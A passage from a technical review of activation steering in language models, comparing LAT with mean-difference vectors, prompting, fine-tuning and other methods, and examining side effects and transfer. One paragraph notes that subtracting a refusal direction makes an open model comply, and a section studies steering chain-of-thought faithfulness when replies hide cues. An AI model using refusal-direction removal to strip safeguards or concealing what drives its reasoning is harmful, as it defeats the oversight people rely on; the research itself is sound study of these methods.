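Reasoning hardly changed, so testing only reasoning would have missed most of the damage. The direction of a side effect can also be unpredictable. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 28% to the left in one model and up to 25% to the right in another.

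For LAT, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement varied widely:

| Target | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | −0.73 | −0.29 | 0.31 |
| Reducing hallucination | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Reducing bias | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

No method closed more than 20% of the gap for bias, so the high ratios there don't mean that LAT reduced bias much. A ratio of 8 could come from closing 8% of the gap with an entanglement of 1 point.

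The low ratios may partly reflect how the researchers set LAT's strength. In Llama, removing the KL limit raised LAT's validation score for one kind of hallucination from 43.3% to 64.7%, and its success at removing refusals from 1.2% to 57.8%. The limit had therefore excluded the settings at which LAT worked, but entanglement often more than doubled without it.

LAT failed to remove refusals in Gemma and Qwen, with or without the limit. The best coefficients for these models were 3 and −3, the ends of the range tested. The vectors have length 1, so these coefficients may have been small compared with the hidden states, and a wider sweep might have found a stronger effect.

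The LAT vectors may also have inconsistent signs across layers. The researchers add them at several layers with a single coefficient, but choose each layer's sign from randomly ordered pairs and skip LAT's usual labelling step, which checks which end means "positive". The additions may then partly cancel, so these results may underestimate the method.

The benchmark also includes a method for reducing spillover that steers only when the prompt's hidden state is similar enough to a chosen reference vector. For refusals, this method was as effective as steering without the KL limit, and entanglement was close to its level with the limit. It worked poorly for bias because the prompts about bias resembled ordinary instructions, so the program often steered when it shouldn't have.

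### Coefficients that depend on the context

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed but calculate a new coefficient for every token at every layer. Their method, CLAS, changes the hidden state h to

*h′ = h + (s · [h, 1]) v*

where v is the steering vector, [h, 1] is the hidden state with a 1 added at the end, and s is a learned "sensing vector". The last number in s is a fixed coefficient, and the others adjust it to the hidden state.

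For example, let v = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 0, 2), so the coefficient is 2 minus the hidden state's first number. The state (−2, 1) gets a coefficient of 4 and moves to (2, 1). The state (2, 1) gets a coefficient of 0 and doesn't move, whereas a fixed coefficient of 4 would move it to (6, 1).

Hsu and colleagues learn s by freezing the model and training the sensing vectors to make a set of desired replies more probable. Ten examples per task are enough. They compared CLAS with a fixed coefficient on 11 tasks, including mathematics, translation and changes of tone. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. Both methods used mean-difference vectors.

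| Model | Fixed coefficient | CLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.6 | 87.2 |

CLAS also did better on average with two other kinds of vector. With one of these, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 42% to 76%, but the score on a task that called for overly complex vocabulary fell from 82% to 77%. A fixed coefficient seems to be enough for some changes of style. Tuning was also faster, taking less than 4 minutes instead of almost 3 hours for the 70B model, because CLAS doesn't need to generate replies at every candidate strength.

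These gains combine the effects of two changes, because CLAS can vary the strength by layer and by input, while the baseline used one coefficient throughout. CLAS also learns directly from the desired replies. In Qwen, it reached 72.4% with random directions, compared with 65.1% for a real concept vector with a fixed coefficient. Successful steering with CLAS is therefore weaker evidence that the vector represents the concept.

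Hsu and colleagues checked for side effects by steering models towards three of the tasks in turn and testing them on all 11. CLAS was consistently among the least damaging methods, but for two of the three targets it did only about as well as a fixed coefficient. Its clearest advantage is a stronger intended effect. Narrow tasks suffered more than general instruction following, which is another reason to test several specific abilities.

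### Rotation at selected layers

Rotation changes a hidden state's direction without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) uses a plane that contains the concept direction and rotates the part of the hidden state in that plane to a chosen angle. Dang and Ngo's Selective Steering instead rotates that part by a chosen amount, and only at some layers.

For example, the hidden state (3, 4, 12) has length 13. If the plane consists of the first two coordinates, Selective Steering with a rotation of 90° gives (−4, 3, 12), which also has length 13. Adding (10, 0, 0) to the original state instead would increase the length to 18.1.

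The practical formula for Angular Steering, as Dang and Ngo print it, preserves the length of a hidden state because it replaces the part in the steering plane with another of equal length. For example, if the plane is that of the first two coordinates and the target angle is 0°, (3, 4, 12) becomes (5, 0, 12), and both have length 13. This contradicts Dang and Ngo's argument that Angular Steering fails because the formula changes the length. A more plausible problem is that (−4, 3, 12) also becomes (5, 0, 12), which erases the difference between the two states. Selective Steering preserves this difference by turning both states by the same angle.

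Selective Steering changes a layer only if the average scores of the positive and negative examples have opposite signs there. This limits steering to layers that separate the two groups, but like the conditional operation, it relies on zero lying between their scores.

In eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, Selective Steering did not push perplexity above the researchers' warning threshold at any angle they tried. Angular Steering often did, especially in the smaller models. Selective Steering also preserved accuracy on general benchmarks better than the alternatives. However, the researchers steered only refusal and used just 100 questions per benchmark, so they could have missed small losses. Selective Steering steers only some layers, which may account for as much of the improvement as its rotation does.

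## How LAT compares with prompting, fine-tuning and other vectors

Most of the experiments so far compare a steered model with an unsteered one, but one could also ask for the behaviour in the prompt, fine-tune the model, or compute the vector another way. In the largest comparisons, LAT does worse than simple alternatives at both reading and steering, although those comparisons leave out parts of the LAT procedure that probably matter.

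### The AxBench comparison

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested LAT on 500 concepts at each of four layers: 10 and 20 in Gemma 2 2B, and 20 and 31 in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept has 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini includes the concept in its answer to an instruction. The other half are ordinary replies from the model to be steered.

For detection, each method scores new texts, including some that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answers ten general instructions per concept. GPT-4o-mini rates each reply on concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, the same measure Yang and colleagues later used. Half the instructions are used to choose among 14 steering strengths, and the final score comes from the other half.

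The prompting baseline uses an instruction that a language model wrote for each concept. In one example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the instruction is to refer to programming constructs and data structures, and the user then asks how to make a cake. A good reply has to contain both a recipe and those references.

The table shows averages over the four sites. The full fine-tuning results cover only the 2B model and 20 concepts. LoReFT learns a small change to the hidden states instead of changing the model's weights.

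| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on hidden states | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and, when added, to make the positive replies more probable.

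LAT's average steering score is very low, at 0.127. A reply with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so at least 87% of the replies scored 0. The linear probe steers even worse, although it is among the best detectors.

Raising the steering strength lowered relevance to the instruction for every method. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first and then fell, so beyond a certain strength both scores got worse. In the later layers, the concept rating mostly kept rising.

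### How much of LAT the benchmark tests

Wu and colleagues build their LAT vector from hidden states at every token in the training texts. They pair these states at random, scale the difference between the two states in each pair to length 1, and run PCA on the scaled differences. They don't use a template to ask the model about the concept, or choose a token where the model would have to judge it.

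Random pairing removes much less unrelated variation here than it does with LAT's own stimuli. The difference between two independently drawn hidden states has twice the covariance of the states themselves. Without the scaling step, PCA on random differences would therefore return the same axis as PCA on the hidden states. If half the states are positive, μ is the gap between the class averages and Σ is the covariance within each class, then

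*covariance of random differences = 2Σ + ½μμᵀ*

Suppose the concept separates the class averages by 4, with a variance of 1 within each class, while something unrelated, such as the kind of word, has a variance of 9 on another axis. The differences have a variance of 2 + 8 = 10 along the concept's axis and 18 along the unrelated one, so PCA returns the unrelated axis. The difference between the class averages would still point along the concept's axis. This may be why LAT and plain PCA score so similarly in AxBench.

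Zou and colleagues also used random pairs, but for a concept they compared the same token at the end of the same template in each pair. This keeps Σ much smaller than it would be if a comma could be paired with a line of code.

Some of the LAT vectors may also have had the wrong sign. Wu and colleagues' description of LAT doesn't include the step that uses labels to choose between v and −v. If they skipped it, some vectors would have detected the concept backwards and steered the model away from it, which would lower both averages.

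The concepts also differ from those Zou and colleagues designed LAT for. Wu and colleagues took them from automatically written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and they say these descriptions often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so most of these concepts, unlike honesty, can be recognised from vocabulary alone.

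AxBench is therefore strong evidence against running PCA on randomly paired tokens, but weaker evidence about the full procedure. Better-matched texts alone don't make LAT work well, though. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it produced only a small gain even with 72 pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Im and Li also found that the mean difference worked better, although they probably subtracted the concept before running PCA.

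### Recursive feature machines and hallucinations

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared LAT with several methods that learn from labelled examples. Their own method uses recursive feature machines, which train a nonlinear classifier and then find the direction that most affects its output. The first step is kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label for a hidden state from its distances to the training examples. The program then computes the classifier's gradient g at each training example, which is the direction in which the output rises fastest, and averages the outer products:

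*M = (1/n) Σ g(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ*

The method retrains the classifier, measuring the distance between states x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), so that directions with little effect on the output count for less. After several rounds, it takes the top eigenvector of M as the concept vector. This is the direction along which the classifier's gradients are largest on average.

For example, if a hidden state has two numbers and the output depends only on the first, every gradient lies along the first axis, so the next round doesn't use the second number and the concept vector is (1, 0). The final step amounts to PCA without centring, applied to gradients instead of differences. It also doesn't determine the vector's sign, so Hsu and colleagues choose the sign that makes the scores correlate positively with the labels.

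Beaglehole and colleagues also score a text along concept vectors from every layer and train a second classifier on all the scores. The table gives the percentage accuracy in detecting hallucinated text on two benchmarks, using hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | HaluEval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 77.3 | 54.5 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 57.8 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 62.6 |
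| Recursive feature machine, best layer | 91.6 | 63.9 |
| Recursive feature machines, all layers | 93.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 65.2 | 66.9 |

On HaluEval, logistic regression at one layer closes 15.5 of the 16.5 points between LAT and the best method. Supervised training therefore accounts for most of the gap, even with a linear classifier on one layer. On FAVA, combining layers helps more, but the results vary by about 4 points between random splits of the data. LAT's score on FAVA is hardly better than the score from never reporting a hallucination. When prompted to judge the texts, Llama correctly identified none of the hallucinations and still scored 54.3%.

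LAT did better when the researchers took vectors from HaluEval's question-answering data and applied them to HaluEval's general set. It scored 80.1%, ahead of logistic regression (71.0%) and linear regression (78.6%) at their best layers. Recursive feature machines combined across layers scored 84.6%.

These figures come from the paper's first version (February 2025). The published version is titled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, according to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*.

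### The token can matter more than the method

Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested five ways of extracting a vector: the mean difference, PCA, linear regression, logistic regression and recursive feature machines. They steered towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and love of particular places. Their training prompts, which resemble LAT's function templates, were 400 general statements, half of which had a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage".

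Each prompt ends with the same four tokens, which open the model's turn. The researchers varied only which of these tokens they recorded activations from. The table gives the percentage of concepts they steered successfully in Llama 3.1 8B with recursive feature machines.

| Token recorded | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker before the word "assistant" | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
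| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Marker after it | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Final line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen separately at each layer | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

For fears, the choice of token alone changes the success rate from 9.3% to 74.5%, and the other four extraction methods showed a similar pattern. The last token, LAT's default for concepts, works almost perfectly for moods but badly for fears, so no single position suits every concept.

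In the last row, the token used at each layer is whichever of the four attends most to the prefix. Davarmanesh and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no training labels with the amount of attention, and steered only the layers where attention to the prefix was unusually high. Together, the three changes raised the success rate to about 95%. LAT could adopt the token rule without changing its PCA step, so the rule is worth trying before abandoning a vector that fails to steer.

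### Sparse autoencoders

LAT starts from a concept the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns directions without being given a concept. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then label each direction, usually by having a language model describe the texts that activate it. To steer, they add the direction for the concept they want or set its activation to a chosen value.

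In AxBench, sparse autoencoders steered slightly better than LAT. Compared concept by concept, with ties counted as half a win, LAT had a win rate of 45.8% against sparse autoencoders, and the mean-difference method had 58.7%. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept in the training examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

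In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels caused much of the weakness. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag it best predicted, filtered the matches by how much the feature affected the model's output, and kept the 50 best per site. In Gemma 2 9B, the features selected for several sites steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, which scored around 0.6.

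The paper's full title says that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still beat them. The results also can't be compared directly with AxBench's, because the new labels are simpler and the researchers steered different layers. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels. But easier labels can't explain all of the improvement in the features' scores, because the features closed most of their gap with prompting on the concept rating.

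The same kind of vector can score about 0.19 or 0.6 depending on how researchers select and label it. This matters for LAT because nobody has yet run a comparable retest of it on AxBench, with its own templates and a carefully chosen token.

### Can steering now beat prompting?

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as a form of steering. They ran the model on the same reply with and without the prompt and subtracted the hidden states. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas LAT's vector changes the hidden state at every token by the same amount.

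Their method, A-PSR, learns to copy this pattern. At every layer, it changes the hidden state h to

*h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z*

where z is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and w and b determine how much each token needs. Training minimises the squared difference between the steered hidden states and those that the prompt produces.

At layer 20 of the 2B model, prompting scored 0.731 on AxBench and A-PSR scored 0.871. For the 9B model, prompting scored 1.075 and A-PSR scored 1.120. A-PSR scored higher because its replies expressed the concept more strongly, but in the 2B model they were also noticeably less relevant.

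Even a fixed vector can do far better than LAT's did. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a single vector to imitate prompts, and adding it at constant strength at layer 20 of the 9B model scored 0.903. At the same layer, the mean difference scored 0.322 and LAT scored 0.127. These low scores therefore mostly reflect how researchers obtained the vectors, at least in the larger model. In the 2B model, the same training reached only 0.311.

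A-PSR no longer leads prompting in Yang and colleagues' broader test of side effects. Averaged over eleven measures, A-PSR lost 11% of the possible range in the 2B model and 12% in the 9B model. Fine-tuning involved a similar trade-off. On English instructions in the 2B model, LoRA raised concept expression more than prompting did (1.08 points against 0.96), but it also lowered relevance more (0.30 against 0.11).

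Steering and prompting also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about reply format, and the table gives the percentage each model followed. The mean-difference method adjusts its strength at each token to reach a score typical of positive examples. The last column uses a single-layer version of their method.

| Model | Prompt | Mean difference | Prompt and mean difference | Prompt and their method |
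|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 29.0 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 39.1 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 19.8 | 62.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 30.8 | 88.7 | 93.1 |

The vector did badly alone, partly because five of the twelve kinds of instruction include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a fixed vector can't specify. Combining it with the prompt worked better than the prompt alone in every model, but made the text slightly less coherent, by up to 6 points out of 100.

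### When a vector is worth having

A well-written prompt is the first thing to try for changing what a model writes, because it needs no access to the hidden states and can express details that a vector can't. Fine-tuning is worth considering when many replies need the same change and there are enough good examples to train on. A vector makes sense in fewer cases.

Vectors are most clearly useful for monitoring. Once the model has computed a hidden state, a dot product takes almost no extra compute, whereas asking another model to judge every reply requires a second run. Vectors can also be more accurate, as the HaluEval results show. But the mean difference or a labelled probe is usually a better choice than LAT for monitoring. LAT became much worse at picking out positive texts when Wu and colleagues reduced them to about 1% of the total.

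Vectors can also help when prompts fail. Users can override a prompt with their own text, as in the jailbreak experiments, where steering restored many of the refusals. A researcher testing an open model for weaknesses can subtract a refusal direction instead of searching for a phrase that makes the model comply. Changing a vector's coefficient adjusts its effect gradually, as with the speed of reasoning. A-PSR is less useful where no prompt works, because it learns from successful prompts.

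A shortage of labels is a weaker reason to choose LAT than it was in 2023. Wu and colleagues generated 144 labelled examples for less than a cent per concept. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the mean difference also kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while LoRA and A-PSR needed more. LAT still has an advantage for concepts that neither people nor models can label reliably, but the vectors for those concepts are also the hardest to check.

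Causal experiments require a vector or some other change to the hidden states, even when prompting works well. A prompt can make a model write about baseball without revealing which internal direction was responsible. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage", which makes it less useful in a product. They value it in research because it tests whether a feature's label describes what the feature does or only reflects the dataset the label came from.

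## Transfer to new prompts and datasets

A vector transfers if it keeps working on inputs that differ in kind from the stimuli used to find it. The prompt may be worded differently, the questions may come from another dataset, or the task may require free text instead of a choice between two answers. Monitoring or steering a deployed model depends on transfer, because users write prompts that no stimulus set covers. Most tests of transfer use mean-difference vectors, so their results apply to LAT only by analogy.

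### Measuring the effect on each input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first systematic test of transfer and defined a measure called steerability. Their questions have two possible answers, y₊, which shows the behaviour, and y₋, which doesn't. The model's preference is the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens:

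*m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)*

They add λv to the hidden states for seven values of λ, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fit a straight line to the results. Steerability is the slope of that line:

*s = Σ (λₖ − λ̄)(mₖ − m̄) / Σ (λₖ − λ̄)²*

The seven multipliers average zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope formula reduces to Σ λₖmₖ / 7. If m takes the values −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the slope is 14/7 = 2. Without steering, this model gives a higher score to the answer that doesn't show the behaviour (m = −1), and at λ = 1 it gives a higher score to the one that does (m = 1).

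An input is anti-steerable if its slope is negative, meaning the vector shifts the model's output in the wrong direction. A dataset's steerability is the average slope of its inputs, so a value of 1 could mean that every input has a slope of 1, or that half have a slope of 4 and half have a slope of −2.

The slope also combines the effects of adding and subtracting the vector. The values −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 give a slope of exactly 1, although adding the vector never helps. Anyone who plans only to add the vector should also compare m at the chosen coefficient with m at zero.

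To measure transfer from dataset A to dataset B, Tan and colleagues divide the steerability of A's vector on B by that of B's own vector on B:

*relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B)*

A ratio of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as B's own vector. The ratio means little when B's own vector barely works, so cases with a denominator below 0.25 are excluded.

### Encouraging results from 2023

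Representation Engineering, which introduced LAT, reports several successful transfers. Its two memorisation vectors, one from quotations and one from literary openings, each identified the famous texts in the other set with high accuracy. The literary vector also transferred in the steering experiment described earlier. But GPT-4 wrote the imitations in both sets, so a vector for GPT-4's style would have transferred too.

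They also computed a bias vector for LLaMA-2-Chat 13B using only statements about race. Subtracting it also changed the model's responses involving gender. In one example, the unsteered model took "she" to refer to a nurse because of the stereotype, and the steered model answered correctly. When the model described made-up sarcoidosis patients, steering reduced the share of women from 97% to 55%. The researchers suggest that the vector represents bias in general. However, a vector that only made the model less likely to give its usual description of a patient could also have moved the share towards 50%.

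In a third case, a vector that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris also worked on a differently worded question. The steered model inferred that the tower and the Louvre were in different cities, so it still placed the Louvre in Paris.

The best later evidence for LAT itself comes from Lin and colleagues. They fitted a thinking-speed vector on mathematics, and it also changed the length of reasoning about science and programming. All these results are averages or single examples, so they don't show how many inputs moved the wrong way.

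### New instructions around the same questions

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the datasets contain 1,000 questions about one trait or behaviour, such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each dataset, the researchers computed a mean-difference vector from the hidden states at the answer token, which was "A" or "B" (or "Yes" or "No"). They balanced the questions so that each answer showed the behaviour equally often.

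The effects of steering varied widely between inputs, even on new questions from the same dataset. Every dataset had some anti-steerable inputs, on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect, and in several datasets these made up almost half. In the datasets where steering worked worst, the effects often formed two clusters, sometimes one on each side of zero.

The researchers then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour in the user's message, the system prompt, or both. In some tests, the instructions in the two places contradicted each other. The table gives rank correlations, which compare only the order of the values.

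| Quantities compared | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability with original prompts and with changed prompts | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Variance between inputs with original prompts and with changed prompts | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Relative steerability and the change in the model's unsteered behaviour | −0.26 | −0.46 |

The first row is encouraging, because a vector that works on the original prompts will probably work on the changed ones too. But a rank correlation would be just as high if every effect had halved, and steerability did fall on average, particularly in Qwen. The relationship in the last row is weak, but it is a problem for steering. Vectors transferred less well to prompts that changed how the unsteered model behaved, and people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't already do.

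Datasets that steered well in one model also tended to steer well in the other, with a correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Since each behaviour had only one dataset, the result could equally mean that some behaviours are easier to steer than others, regardless of how the questions are written.

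The tests also provide evidence about the linear representation hypothesis. Success on familiar prompts shows only that the representation is linear locally, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Tan and colleagues point out that transfer requires the same direction to work across much more of the space of hidden states.

### From multiple choice to free text

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested transfer across a larger change in prompts. They computed mean-difference vectors from two-option questions in Llama 3 8B and 70B, then tested them on 540 questions written to resemble real use. The test questions covered nine targets, including honesty, power-seeking and the "Big Five" personality traits. Half presented a choice in ordinary words, such as whether to follow instructions exactly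 or do what seems best. The other half were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis.

On held-out questions from the original datasets, the vectors made the intended answers more likely at strengths up to about 2 in the 8B model and 6 in the 70B. On the 540 new questions, they had no obvious effect, although there may be a faint positive trend between strengths of −2 and 2 in the 8B and 70B models. Vectors made from a single pair of descriptions did no better and damaged the text more. More training data would probably not have helped, since performance on the original datasets levelled off at around 100 examples.

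This is a serious failure, but the scoring may have hidden some successes. Llama 3 70B rated each reply for behaviour and coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings. A vector that strengthened the behaviour but made the text slightly less coherent could therefore fail to raise the combined score. The main results also average over all nine targets, so one or two vectors that worked could have barely changed the average.

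The result also conflicts with Im and Li's finding that similar vectors changed Llama 2's free-form replies. Im and Li took their test questions from the same datasets as the vectors and removed the answer options, so a vector may still work when the format changes but fail when the subject and style change too. Hao and colleagues changed all three at once, so it is hard to tell which change made the transfer fail.

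### When the test set matters more than the vector

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how well steering vectors from each of several settings transfer to the others. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. The cue was the opinion of a Stanford professor, a block of metadata, a hint about the grader, or an improper insider tip. They counted a chain of thought as faithful if it mentioned the cue. For each setting, they took the average hidden state of replies that mentioned the cue and subtracted the average for replies that ignored it.

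Steering had little effect in Gemma 3 4B and a small, inconsistent effect in Qwen 3.5 9B. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B when the vector came from the same cue and dataset as the test. Each number is a percentage of all replies, and the net changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Dataset | Cue | Started mentioning the cue | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
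| MMLU | Professor | 29 | 3 | +26 |
| BBH | Professor | 13 | 3 | +10 |
| GPQA | Professor | 22 | 16 | +6 |
| GPQA | Metadata | 19 | 15 | +4 |
| GPQA | Grader | 15 | 15 | +1 |
| GPQA | Insider tip | 28 | 9 | +18 |

Steering changed many more replies on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than the net change suggests. With the professor cue, it changed 38% of the replies, and about two-fifths of those changes were for the worse. With the grader cue, it changed nearly a third of the replies, with almost no net benefit.

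Nguyen and colleagues then arranged the results in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training setting and a column for each test setting. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors from other settings worked about as well on average as the test setting's own vector. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of the test setting's own vector, at 0.87 between cues and 0.97 between datasets. It correlated only weakly with the vector's effect in its own training setting, at 0.11 between cues and 0.22 between datasets. In Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU worked on GPQA despite having no clear effect on their own datasets.

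The high correlations are partly due to shared noise, because both effects came from the same test questions and the same unsteered replies. Using separate halves of the questions lowered the correlations to 0.41 and 0.75. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the smaller samples, but the result for cues is much less certain than it appears from the correlation of 0.87. They also chose the steering layer separately for each setting, so differences between datasets may be partly due to the different layers.

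The BBH vector worked on MMLU even though it was nearly perpendicular to the MMLU vector. Vectors that the researchers optimised to produce suitable replies were also nearly perpendicular to the mean-difference vectors, yet had similar effects. If so many directions work, comparing them with random vectors is especially important, because any disturbance might make the model reconsider the prompt and mention the cue.

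With the faithfulness vector, the share of cue-following replies that hid the cue fell from 31% to 5% on MMLU, but only from 39% to 37% on GPQA with the professor cue. Most of the additional mentions of the cue on GPQA came from replies that hadn't chosen the cued answer, so they may not have made the reasoning more faithful.

### Vectors that learn the answer label

Confounded stimuli are a common reason for failed transfer, because the accidental feature and the behaviour may come apart in new data.

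*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* shows how much damage the label vectors described earlier can do. Llama 3.2 1B almost always answered that a second sentence followed from a first, even when the correct answer was "contradiction". It therefore said correctly that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrongly that "Alice is married to Bob" implies "Alice is married to Alice". The researchers steered the model at layer 13 of 16 with a vector built from its right and wrong answers.

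Steering only on the questions about contradictions raised accuracy from 0 to 100%. On 500 questions of the kind the model already answered correctly, steering lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" 298 times when the second sentence followed from the first. A vector from PCA did little better, at 44.2%. With vectors from a dataset of more natural sentences, accuracy on questions of this kind fell to 35.4%.

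The vector changed the answer without improving the reasoning. Steering only at the final label produced the full apparent repair, while steering only during the chain of thought produced none of it. On three other reasoning tasks, adding a constant to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as the vector.

The paper reports inconsistent results for weaker steering. According to its text, no strength repaired the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but its list of results shows perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. So the damage is well established only at the chosen strength of 1.5.

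Balanced stimuli don't always prevent label effects. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, but their corrigibility vector still worked better when "B" was the corrigible answer, and their self-awareness vector worked better when "A" was the self-aware answer. In some datasets, the position or wording of the answer explained much of the variation between inputs. Correcting for the model's ordinary preference for a letter can't fix this, because the correction changes m by the same amount at every λ and so doesn't change the slope.

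### Poorly separated classes

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* investigates why some behaviours steer more reliably than others. It tests Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of the same kind. For each dataset, it computes the steering vector as a mean difference over 250 pairs and tests it on 500 questions. An input counts as anti-steerable if adding the vector at λ = 1 lowers m. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

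Two properties of the training data predicted both the average effect and the share of anti-steerable inputs. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the same mean, (3, 0), as the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). But the average cosine similarity with that mean is 0.95 for the first set and 0.6 for the second, so the mean describes the first set better.

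A short vector is a related warning sign. When differences point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel, so their mean is shorter than a typical difference. Individual differences were about twice as long as the mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the mean is about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second.

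The other predictor is how well the vector separates positive from negative examples. The thesis measures this with the discriminability index:

*d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))*

where the means and variances are those of the two groups' scores along the vector. Suppose that the means are 1 and −1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, d′ is 4, and if the scores follow a bell curve, about 2% of the negative examples lie on the positive side of zero. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and the share rises to 31%. A fixed shift then starts from very different places for different inputs. Even in the datasets that steered badly, other directions could separate the classes completely.

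The thesis compared seven ways of writing the training prompts, using instructions, five worked examples, a supplied answer, or combinations of these. The resulting vectors had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. No type of prompt was clearly best, and all of them still left 29 to 43% of inputs anti-steerable. The datasets that were easy to steer were mostly the same for each type, but the individual inputs varied much more. For some pairs of types, inputs that were easier to steer with one tended to be harder to steer with the other.

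This comparison matters for LAT's function templates, which also use opposed instructions. With instructions and no supplied answer, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, but these vectors didn't steer better. Repeating the same two instructions in every pair produces a consistent difference whether or not that difference represents the behaviour, so high agreement is useful for comparing datasets but not for choosing between prompts.

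### Inputs that already show the behaviour

A vector can also appear to transfer badly because the new inputs leave less room for improvement. If a reply already shows the behaviour without steering, its score on a yes-or-no measure can only stay the same or fall.

Suppose a vector produces the behaviour in half of the replies that lack it, but removes it from a fifth of those that have it. On a dataset where 20% of replies already show the behaviour, the net change is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 20 = +36 points. Where 80% already do, it is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20 = −6 points. The vector therefore appears to increase the behaviour on one dataset and reduce it on the other, even though it acts in the same way on both.

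Starting rates don't fully explain the differences in steering's effect, however. Without steering, Gemma 3 12B mentioned the professor in 62% of its MMLU replies and 55% of its GPQA replies, so there was slightless room for an increase on MMLU. But steering added the mention to about three-quarters of the MMLU replies that lacked it and half of the GPQA ones. It also removed the mention from about 5% of the MMLU replies that had it, compared with 29% on GPQA.

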